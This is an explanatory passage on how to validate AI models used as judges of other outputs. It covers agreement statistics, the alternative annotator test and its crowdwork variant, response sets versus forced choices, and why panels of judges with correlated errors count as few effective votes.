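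Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree. Suppose three experts answer yes or no and are unanimous on 40% of items. A judge that tossed a coin would match at least one expert on all the disputed items and half of the unanimous ones, or 80% of the total. It would match the majority 50% of the time. So 83% agreement with at least one expert is weak evidence that the real judge was much better than a coin toss, though it may have been, because guessing is harder with more than two options.

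Changing the items can affect agreement as much as the choice of reference does. In another study from the review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but at only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. A developer should therefore include difficult and unusual items in the test sample if the judge will be used on such items.

### The alternative annotator test

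*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a judge is good enough to replace a rater, which none of these measures can determine. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The analyst leaves out one rater and calculates, for every item, what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge and what share gave the same label as the absent rater. J is the proportion of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the absent rater does. H is the proportion on which the absent rater matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both. The judge beats this rater if a paired t-test shows that

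J > H − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The analyst repeats this for each rater and adjusts for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge matches the others better on 25 of 100 items, the absent rater does so on 20, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so J is 0.80 and H is 0.75. The judge's lead of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.067, so it isn't significant without ε. With ε at 0.1, the threshold is 0.65, and the judge's margin of 0.15 is significant before adjusting for multiple tests. With enough items, a judge slightly worse than the raters can pass, so the analyst should choose ε before seeing the results.

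Calderon and colleagues tried six models with up to four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. So replacement is often possible, but a single model and prompt will pass less often than the best of many combinations.

A judge can also pass the test while ignoring a minority of raters. In the earlier pool, seven raters share one taste, three share another, and the two groups disagree on half of the pairs. A judge that always picks the majority's answer will match the other raters better than each minority rater does on every disputed pair. It will tie with each majority rater on every pair, which is enough to win with any positive ε. It therefore beats all ten raters, even though it disagrees with three of them on half of the pairs. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks that takes minority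 opinions into account.

The test requires the same raters to label every item, which rarely happens on crowdwork sites. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program resamples the items, draws three human labels for each one, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10% (the default limit) in at least 95% of the resamples. On MultiPref, where human alpha was 0.28, alpha could therefore fall by about 0.07.

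Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges with a standard chain-of-thought prompt passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Choosing the best prompting technique for each combination raised this to 95, though some of the extra passes may be luck because each judge had several attempts. Results depended heavily on the task. No judge passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed closely there, with an alpha of 0.90. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

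In simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass the test when people hardly agreed (human alpha below 0.1), so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. Developers who care about both groups can run the test separately for each. If they don't know who belongs to which group, they can use a stricter version that also rejects judges whose labels make the panel too uniform.

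### When several ratings are acceptable

Asking raters for a single answer can also make a judge look better or worse than it is. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choices with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. They describe the forced choices as

O = F E θ

where θ is the share of raters who would accept each response set after careful thought, E describes how often they make errors, and F describes how they pick one answer from the set. O is the share of raters who choose each answer.

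Suppose that 30% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called harmless, and 40% find both answers reasonable. If four fifths of the last group choose "harmless" when forced to pick, 38% of all raters will choose "toxic". Now suppose an AI judge rates the same comment repeatedly and has the same three-way split of views, but picks "toxic" four fifths of the time when it finds both answers reasonable. About 62% of its verdicts will be "toxic". The judge will look much stricter than the human raters, even though it agrees with them about which answers are reasonable.

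The opposite mistake is also possible, because a judge can match people's forced choices by coincidence even if it accepts different answers than they do. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity and found that common validation methods could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected.

The model assumes that all raters have the same error rates and pick from a given response set in the same way. This may not hold if, for example, people in one country call ambiguous comments toxic and people in another call them harmless. Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, so recovering the response sets requires guessing how raters picked. Developers who collect new labels can avoid guessing by adding a "both are reasonable" option, and they should offer the judge the same option.

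### Panels of judges

Developers often try to make up for the faults of individual judges by having several models vote. A panel of judges is a small rater pool, and it has the same weakness as a pool of people who share a taste. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is ρ, the panel's effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges equals the actual number when the judges are independent (ρ = 0) and falls to one when they always make the same errors (ρ = 1). For any ρ above 0, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added.

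Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Each question had labels from 100 people, and an error meant disagreeing with their majority. On the main dataset, ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

and no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights hardly helped, because they also treat the judges' errors as independent.

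This is why unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and made independent errors, their unanimous verdicts would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In Kohli's data, the figure was only 90.9%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. If every model on a panel favors confident writing, a confident but false answer can win all nine votes, and a tenth judge with the same bias would add no information.

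Mixing model families didn't make the judges' errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, ρ was 0.206 and the effective number of judges was about 3.5. Judges from the same family didn't share more errors than judges from different families on this dataset, although they did on another.

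The most accurate judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among strong models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between strong and open-weight models was only 0.07, so adding five open-weight judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%, so a higher effective number isn't enough reason to add weak judges.

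Some of the correlation between strong judges' errors could come from wrong reference labels. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong and each judge independently makes real mistakes on another 4% of pairs. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, will be 0.46, because judges that correctly reject the wrong labels are marked wrong on the same pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed ρ for their open-weight judges, but those judges were much less accurate, so wrong labels caused a smaller share of their apparent errors. On matters of taste, the reference may just record one group's preference.

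Ignoring the correlation can also make one system look better than another when the evidence is weak. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In up to 28% of draws, the preference was significant only if every vote counted as independent. Averaging the votes on each pair and treating each pair as one observation avoids this mistake.

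Other comparisons also show at most small gains from panels. Reese and colleagues' three-model panel had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for its best member. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, averaging several AI judges improved the match with the group mean only modestly, while averaging more people improved it substantially. The healthcare review found panels among the judges with the highest agreement, but it compared different studies with different tasks.

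A panel's error correlation also depends on whose labels define an error. If every judge sides with the seven majority raters in the earlier example, the panel makes no errors when scored against those raters' labels, but every judge is wrong on the same half of the pairs when scored against the three minority raters' labels. A developer who has labels from several groups should therefore check the panel against each group separately.
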